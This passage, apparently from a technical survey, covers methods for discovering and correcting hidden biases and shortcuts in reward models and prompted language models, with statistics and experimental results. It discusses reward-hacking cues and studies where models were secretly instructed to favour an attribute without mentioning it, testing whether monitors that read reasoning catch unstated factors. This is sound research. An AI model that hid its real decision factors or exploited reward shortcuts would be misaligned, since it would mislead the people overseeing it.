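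These features show which preferences a dataset could measure at all. If both answers in every pair use the same tone, the labels can't reveal a preference about tone. To find the preferences that people expressed, Movva and colleagues fit

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell),$$

where $y=1$ means that the first answer won, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in length. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it goes with longer answers.

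Some of the seven datasets analysed contradict each other. On LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. A reward model trained on both would get conflicting training signals about refusals.

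The features accounted for about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss some of what drives people's choices. They are also only correlated with those choices, though Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if the feature didn't cause anyone's choice.

Relabelling the harmful LMArena examples in response to these findings raised safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. However, analysing the labels can't reveal a preference that arises in the reward model itself. For example, if no labeller ever saw triple spaces, the labels contain no information about them.

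### Writing the reward model out as a rubric

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI called ARGO, which tries to write down everything a reward model values. It trains a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. A judge model grades pairs of answers with each rubric, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics that make the judge agree with the reward model:

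$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(y_1>y_2\mid x),\;p_{\text{judge}}(y_1>y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big].$$

The KL term measures how far apart the two models' preference probabilities are, and it is zero when they match.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this method to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model rewarded concrete results even when they contained minor inaccuracies, as well as accepting the user's premise and sounding confident. The rubric for the second penalised invented details and long menus of options. A third reward model, for web pages, preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons.

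These are broad preferences that plausibly matter in training. Sodhi and colleagues warn that the first set could make a model flattering, as happened with GPT-4o. But the rubrics for ordinary users were only about 76% accurate, so they leave out a lot. They are especially likely to miss a rare quirk, because adding it would hardly improve agreement. ARGO also doesn't edit answers to test whether the reward model uses each criterion. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether removing a criterion from a rubric and then training on the edited rubric would remove the behaviour.

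### From a discovered preference to a repair

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers both the search for unwanted preferences and the repair. It trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as restating the user's details, and must pass two tests. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's reward.

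Explanations that pass become positive training examples for the explainer, and ones that fail become negative examples. For one reward model, training on these examples raised the share of explanations that passed in both directions from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. More than half of the trained explainer's explanations still failed, so each one needs to be tested.

From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious behaviours:

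- padding the answer with repetition
- using polished, expert-sounding language
- restating the user's context
- adding neighbouring topics
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise-looking uncertainty

The explainer wasn't limited to a fixed list of behaviours, but its training data included two collections chosen to cover known ways of exploiting reward models, so the search still used some prior knowledge.

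For the repair, GPT-4o added one of the behaviours to the rejected answer in each of many preference pairs, and the reward model trained on the result. A control model trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both test resistance to superficial cues:

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
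| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone accounted for more than half of each gain. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data clearly helped the first two models but made almost no difference to the Skywork model. This is good evidence that discovered preferences can guide a repair, at least for weaker reward models. He and colleagues didn't compare training on the targeted data with training against a standard list of known biases, so it's unclear how much the search itself helped.

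Developers can also repair a reward model without first identifying the unwanted preference. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model to steer a language model towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly, then fine-tune the reward model on those answers. They report average robustness gains of 35% to 45%. The method produces examples of failures, but developers still have to work out what the reward model had been using to score answers if they want to know.

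### Named biases that resist correction

Someone who already has a name for a bias can try a much cheaper remedy. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B, for biases on a prepared list. To remove one, they take the average internal activation for answers with the attribute and subtract the average for answers without it. After scaling the result to length one, they have a direction $p$, which they remove from each activation $h$:

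$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1, which removes the direction completely.

This worked reasonably well for three biases:

- **Length.** An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had apparently overcorrected. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both cases.
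- **Uncertainty.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The remedy reduced this penalty in all five models.
- **Position.** Every model favoured some positions in a list of options. The remedy significantly reduced this in three of them.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when Fein and colleagues removed all three directions together.

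Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Skywork-V2-8B favoured the wrong suggestion 31% of the time, and the rate ranged from 24% to 63% across the five models. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to favour a user's suggestion when it was right. The reward models also slightly favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues argue that removing a single direction can't fix this either, because style is mixed up with content.

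Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the reward model's last layer instead. If $w$ is the layer's weights and $C_a$ is the direction associated with attribute $a$, the new weights are

$$w_a=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C_a}{C_a^{\top}C_a+\epsilon}\,C_a,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the reward is a weighted sum of the last activations, this is essentially the same operation as Fein and colleagues' remedy. The main differences are in how Liu and colleagues choose the direction and strength, and in which edits they apply. They prepare edits for a fixed list of attributes, including length, confidence, sycophancy and emoji. For a new dataset, they pick the attributes that most affect the rewards, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

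Combining several edits raised average accuracy on three tests of superficial bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. But an attribute can affect rewards because it is useful. If longer answers really are better in some dataset, the selection step could still flag the preference for length for removal.

Unlike most of this work, Liu and colleagues also trained language models with the edited rewards. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words when it was trained with the edited reward model and 331 with the original. Its sycophancy score was 0.04 instead of 0.08, and its quality score was slightly higher. The lower sycophancy score doesn't contradict Fein and colleagues' result, because these scores don't show whether the model also agreed less with users who were right.

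Testing the trained model matters because a repair can look successful on fixed answers and still fail. *Reward Bias Substitution* used Skywork-V2-8B to train a small Llama model with a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The paper also proves that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere. It surveys 30 published works on mitigation, and none reports enough evidence to tell the two apart.

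### Relying on a judge

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, provided the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. Several of their own results make this doubtful. Two of the 10 biases are suggesting that the user talk to a mental health professional and briefly explaining a technical term. The first might help someone who believes in a frightening conspiracy theory, and the second could help many readers, but on average the judge favored answers without them. Whether that was right depends on the user and the answer, which a single win rate can't capture.

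The definition also excludes biases that the two models share. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Skywork-V2-8B both favoured confident answers too much, the judge's win rate would be above 50% and the search would discard the attribute. Wang and colleagues note that their method works for any two models, even if neither is better. It finds disagreements between them, so showing that the reward model is at fault requires a separate argument.

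The definition of a bias also misses harmless phrases, because it requires the judge to prefer answers without them. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters, but the judge's win rate was exactly 50%, so the phrase doesn't count as a bias. It is still clearly a shortcut, since it has nothing to do with whether the code works. A search for shortcuts should also keep attributes that change the reward but leave the judge's win rate near 50%.

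Replacing the judge with people wouldn't settle what is undesirable. LMArena's voters disliked refusals, even of requests that other annotators wanted models to refuse. People's answers can also be unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's judgment of harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Using several judges, and having people read the pairs those judges disagree on, would at least show which biases depend on the choice of judge.

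## Hidden decision factors in prompted language models

Someone who uses a language model to screen job applications often doesn't train it for the task. They write a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and read the answers. They have no training set in which to check which words correlate with which labels, and often no record of which decisions were right. If the model runs only on its provider's servers, they can't examine its weights or activations, which rules out most attribution methods. They can still change the input and see whether the answer changes.

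### Instinctive and acquired shortcuts

Song and colleagues divide the shortcuts of prompted models by origin. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences that come from a model's training, whatever examples the prompt contains. A model may favour common label words or the first option in a list, or rely on information from training instead of the text. Given a sentence that mentions only Bill Gates's visit to a Microsoft building, the model may identify him as the company's founder.

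Acquired shortcuts come from the examples in the prompt. If all the examples that mention cities are negative and all those that mention countries are positive, the model may label a new text about a city as negative.

A user can remove a shortcut acquired from a prompt's examples by changing them, but such shortcuts are hard to avoid. Suppose a prompt has eight examples, four with each label. A word that occurs in three of them has a one in seven chance of appearing with only one label by luck, and eight texts contain many such words. Statistical tests designed for thousands of examples can't show which of these words affect the model's answers. Running the same input with and without the examples helps separate acquired shortcuts from others, since an effect that remains without the examples must come from elsewhere.

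### Six preset types

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* shows how researchers tested prompted models in 2024. Its test set, Shortcut Suite, covers six types of shortcut known from earlier work. Three are the HANS rules. For the other three, the researchers edited 3,000 MNLI pairs:

- **Negation:** they added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis.
- **Position:** they added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times, at the start or end of a sentence.
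- **Style:** they rewrote the premise in the English of the Bible.

The added phrases are always true, so the correct label stays the same. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% on the original pairs to 54.3% with the negation phrases and 67.4% with the repeated phrases. Because accuracy also fell with the repeated phrases, which contain no negation, part of the drop with the negation phrases may come from the oddness of the sentences. But GPT-4 also predicted contradiction more often on the negation set, which suggests that the negation itself had an effect.

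Adding three random MNLI examples to the prompt made some models much less accurate. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 40.2% to 9.3% on HANS pairs where the constituent rule gives the wrong answer. The model may have learned the rule from the examples, or the examples may have strengthened a preference it already had. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.0% to 94.0% on the same constituent pairs, but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on pairs where the subsequence rule gives the wrong answer.

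These models are now several generations old, but a preset list still has the same limit. Knowing the six types helps little in predicting what might sway a model that judges loan applications.

### Searching without a list

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for hidden decision factors using only a model's answers. They use "bias" for any input attribute that systematically shifts decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair. They look for biases that don't appear as reasons in the model's written reasoning, because someone monitoring the model by reading that reasoning would miss them.

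They tested seven models from 2025 on three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software engineering job (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 applications) and admitting students to a university (1,500 applications). The loan and university applications are synthetic. The search has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The pipeline sorts the inputs into 10 groups by similarity and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 inputs and lists attributes that might influence a decision. As in UNMASK, the candidates therefore come from a language model, which here doesn't see the tested model's answers.
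2. **Edit.** GPT-4.1 mini writes two versions of each input, one that promotes the attribute and one that reduces or removes it.
3. **Check the edits.** GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs for each attribute. The attribute stays only if at least 75% of these pairs differ in little else that could affect the decision.
4. **Check ordinary reasoning.** The pipeline drops an attribute if the tested model already cites it as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to unedited inputs.
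5. **Test.** The model judges both versions of 200 inputs, then of more inputs in stages. The pipeline drops an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the answers where the decision changed.

The final tests use 766 to 2,500 pairs for each attribute, so the 30 inputs that inspired the candidates are only a small part of the evidence.

### McNemar's test on a loan decision

Each pair of versions produces two yes-or-no decisions. If the attribute has no effect, the decision should change in one direction about as often as in the other. McNemar's test therefore ignores the pairs where both decisions are the same. If $b$ pairs get a yes only for the first version and $c$ only for the second, the statistic is

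$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4 approved 6.0 percentage points more loans when the application gave the applicant a minority ethnicity. This result covers 1,490 pairs, and the published effect and p-value imply roughly these counts:

| Decisions on the two versions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approved only with minority ethnicity | 119 |
| Approved only with majority ethnicity | 30 |
| Same decision on both | 1,341 |

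The difference of 89 pairs is 6.0% of 1,490. The statistic is $89^2/149\approx 53.2$, and the probability of a value at least this high by chance is about $3\times10^{-13}$.

The 30 pairs that went the other way show that single examples can mislead. The models' answers include some randomness, so a few decisions would change even between two identical applications. In one pair, the applicant is a janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude called the income a possible sign of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, and strong when it described him as African American. The evidence that ethnicity mattered comes from the full count, not from this one pair.

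For Claude's loan decisions, 84 attributes reached the statistical test, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted p-value from 0.05 to about 0.0006. Checking the results after every stage also gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which demands much stronger evidence early on:

$$\alpha_s=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right].$$

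Here $\alpha'$ is the corrected threshold, $z_{\alpha'/2}$ is the corresponding normal score, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $t_s$ is the share of the inputs used so far. To stop after 200 of the 2,500 loan applications, the p-value must be below $10^{-33}$. After 1,490, the limit is about 0.000009. The p-value for ethnicity is well below that, so the test could stop there.

The pipeline also drops an attribute when its simulated chance of reaching significance is below 1%. Early stopping saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost about $5,000 in model usage, or $97 per reported bias.

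Arcuschin and colleagues also report that only 67% of their 52 biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. This figure understates the evidence, because their formula treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants and ignores the pairing. For the ethnicity result, they give an interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points, while using the paired counts above gives about 4.4 to 7.5.

### Effects in seven models

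The 52 biases shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6.0 points, with an average of 3.4. Many are different wordings of the same thing. In hiring alone, six of the reported attributes concern gender, with edits that change names, pronouns or explicit mentions. The table counts the models with at least one hidden effect of each kind:

| Direction of the effect | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
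| Favours women | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Favours ethnic minorities | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Favours fluent English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Favours formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Favours a minority religion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Favours Spanish speakers | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All the gender effects favoured women, and all the ethnic effects favoured minorities. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had already found both effects on the same résumés in 2025, after choosing by hand what to test. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they don't test this.

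The rediscovery is weaker evidence that the search works than it appears, because the prompt asks o3 for attributes that a "malicious or biased human" might use and gives protected attributes as an example. Almost any capable model would list gender and race in response. The effect of formal writing is better evidence of discovery, because nobody had previously listed it as a factor for this task. Formal writing raised loan approvals by 3.3 points for one Gemma model and 4.4 for another.

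A factor that a search finds in one task may not affect another. Arcuschin and colleagues found that formal writing had no significant effect in hiring. Fluent English had a very large effect in the same task, 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its answers, so it wasn't hidden.

Repeated searches gave mostly consistent results. In five searches of loan decisions by Gemma 3 12B, gender appeared every time, fluent English and formal writing four times, and minority ethnicity twice. No two searches found opposite effects for the same factor. A single search can therefore miss a real effect, but it seems unlikely to get the direction of an effect wrong.

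### Planted secret biases

To measure how much the pipeline misses, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases through the prompt. In 40 cases, they told Gemma 3 27B to approve every loan for one side of an attribute, reject every loan for the other, and never mention the attribute. The pipeline detected 34 of these secret biases (85%) and got the direction right for each one it detected. In another 40 cases, the prompt told the model to state its bias openly, and the pipeline correctly excluded all of them.

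The 85% mainly measures how well the pipeline recognises a hidden factor once o3 has proposed it, because the planted attributes came from the pipeline's own list of candidates. It doesn't measure how often o3 would propose the right factor, which is the hardest part of the search. A rule to approve or reject every time is also much stronger than an effect of three points.

All six misses happened because GPT-5 mini, which checks the reasoning, classified the answers as citing the attribute. It agreed with human annotators on 84% of a separate sample, and it tended to err by marking citations where they found none. This makes the pipeline more likely to miss a hidden bias than to report one that the tested model had acknowledged.

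### Confounded edits and missing candidates

The check on the edits removed 235 of 556 attributes, including 167 of the 257 for hiring. The longer versions of résumés added achievements and the shorter ones cut them, so a preference for the longer version could be sensible. One edit to school prestige replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. Edits meant to change a candidate's apparent age also changed their experience.

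Removing these attributes avoids false conclusions, but it leaves length, prestige and age untested in hiring, where all three could be shortcuts. Better edits might make some of them testable, for example by comparing two schools of different prestige that award the same degree.

Some confounded edits probably passed the check. In one pair meant to differ only in tone, the casual applicant has been "pretty good" with money and wants a nice vacation, while the formal applicant has managed money "diligently" and wants to take their family. A lender could reasonably treat diligence as information about the applicant. A person rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale as GPT-5.2. The two ratings were within one point for 80% of the pairs, but one point can decide whether a pair counts as acceptable.

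The Spanish result raises a similar question because some of the edits also added experience, such as translating documents. Arcuschin and colleagues compared Spanish with French, German and Mandarin in four models, using 200 pairs for each combination. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This fits their suggestion that the models respond partly to perceived ethnicity, but none of the results was significant after correction.

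The pipeline can test only the attributes that o3 proposes or users add. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest widening the list with an evolutionary search, the approach used to find a reward model's preference for triple spaces.

### Hidden factors and shortcuts

A hidden factor isn't necessarily a shortcut. The loan applications have no repayment records, so nobody can check whether formal writing predicts repayment or whether the link would hold elsewhere. The paired test shows that the model relies on writing style, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

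One result shows why this judgment is necessary. In a separate experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues tested 281 attributes on an older model, Gemma 2 9B. The only hidden bias they reported was a preference for loans that were small relative to the applicant's income, which is exactly what a lender should consider. (Its p-value, 0.001, is also above the threshold of about 0.0002 that they state for this experiment.)

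A model can also cite a shortcut in its stated reasoning. In one test, adding a sentence that showed willingness to learn, such as a mention of online courses, raised the interview rate by 18 points. The pipeline excluded this attribute because the model always cited it. But any applicant could add such a sentence, so it may be a poor guide to who can do the job, even when the model cites it. Someone searching for shortcuts should keep the attributes excluded for this reason and judge them too.

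The same check explains why the pipeline found no hidden biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's university admissions decisions. Grok mentioned personal characteristics so often that the pipeline dropped 69 of 79 attributes before testing them. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and the checker could count even this as citing it. Finding no hidden biases therefore isn't evidence that Grok ignores race or gender in its decisions.

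In the only available comparison, training a model to reason didn't make it disclose more of the factors behind its decisions. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ had reinforcement learning for reasoning. Of the attributes that significantly affected loan decisions, the reasoning check excluded 97.0% for QwQ and 97.2% for Qwen2.5, leaving three hidden biases in each.

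### Averaging over edited inputs

Counterfactual edits can also reduce reliance on a factor without retraining. In counterfactual test-time augmentation, the model answers several versions of the same input, one for each value of the shortcut, and the user averages the answers. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, write this as

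$$f_w(x)=\sum_s w_s(x)\,M(\tau(x,s)).$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is the input $x$ edited to have shortcut value $s$, $M$ is the model's probability for the label of interest, and the weights $w_s$ sum to one. Some familiar remedies are special cases, such as shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question several times and combining the answers so that no option benefits from its position.

Suppose a model has to tell paralegals from attorneys by their biographies. In its training data, the two jobs are equally common, 95% of the paralegals are women and 95% of the attorneys are men. Judged only by the work it describes, one biography is 80% likely to be a paralegal's. A model that also uses gender gives "paralegal" a probability of 0.987 if the biography is about a woman and 0.174 if it is about a man. Averaging these two probabilities equally gives 0.58 whether the biography is about a woman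 or a man, so gender no longer affects the answer.

That average is less confident than the correct 0.80. Matton and colleagues prove that the best weight for each shortcut value is its probability in the training data, given the rest of the text. Here, the probability that a biography with this content is about a woman is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.05=0.77$. The weighted average is then $0.77\times0.987+0.23\times0.174\approx0.80$.

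The proof assumes that the edits change only the shortcut and that the model has learned the training probabilities accurately. It also assumes, like the argument for product of experts, that the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known. Under these assumptions, changing the shortcut shifts the log-odds of every prediction by a fixed amount:

$$\operatorname{logit}M(\tau(x,s))=\operatorname{logit}f^*(x)+\log\frac{P(s\mid y=1)}{P(s\mid y=0)},$$

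where $f^*(x)$ is the prediction from the legitimate content alone. Any fixed set of weights therefore ranks the inputs in the right order, even if the probabilities are off.

The best weights depend on training data that the user normally can't see. Matton and colleagues estimate them from how probable the model finds each edited text. This requires access to the probabilities of the input's tokens, which many closed models don't provide. It can also fail if one edit is simply more fluent than another. Their full method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled inputs and uses equal weights if any check fails:

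1. Changing the shortcut must shift the predictions substantially.
2. The estimated weights must not fall almost entirely on one value.
3. The weights must vary with the content in the way the theory predicts.

### Results when the cue misleads and when it helps

Matton and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the models graded solutions to maths problems in prompts where the user had added an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, they told attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. The score is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

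The fine-tuned models in the table were trained on data in which the shortcut was strongly linked to the label. The helpful test data preserve that link, and the misleading test data reverse it.

| Task and model | Cue misleads: ordinary | Cue misleads: averaged | Cue helps: ordinary | Cue helps: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, prompted only | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.948 | 0.609 |
| Occupation, prompted only | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.792 |
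| Maths, fine-tuned | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.961 | 0.725 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.988 | 0.921 |

For the fine-tuned models, the averaged scores on the misleading data are close to or above those of models fine-tuned on balanced data, which scored 0.688 on maths and 0.938 on occupation. However, the large gain for prompted models on maths is partly due to the misleading data, which penalises following the user's opinion. When the user's opinion was unrelated to the truth, averaging raised the score only from 0.549 to 0.609. The models weren't good at grading the solutions, which averaging can't fix.

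Deleting the cue often worked about as well as averaging for ranking. Without the user's opinion, the prompted models scored 0.619 on maths, but their probabilities were less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.363 compared with 0.152 for averaging. Deleting gender from the biographies gave a score of 0.785, close to the 0.792 from averaging.

Contextual calibration, which doesn't need a named shortcut, did much worse here. It replaces the input with something empty, such as "N/A", to see which label the model favours anyway, then corrects every prediction for that preference. This left the maths score unchanged at 0.113, because applying the same correction to every example doesn't change their order. It therefore can't undo the effect of an opinion that differs between examples.

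### Why averaging still needs a search

Averaging works only if someone has named the shortcut, listed its possible values and found a reliable way to edit it. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their method with shortcut discovery. Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline already provides most of what is needed, since it gives instructions for adding and removing each factor it reports. For the loan task, one could average Gemma's answers over a formal and a casual version of each application. Neither paper tests this combination.

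This would become expensive with several factors. Averaging over gender, ethnicity, tone and fluency, with two values each, would take 16 versions of every application. The edits also have to be good. Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to change the gender in each biography and Claude Sonnet to check the result, even though their classifiers were much smaller than either model.

If a closed model returns only a decision, the user would have to sample each version several times to estimate a probability. With a single answer per version, the janitor's loan application gets one approval and one rejection. These average to one half, so someone still has to decide whether to approve the loan.
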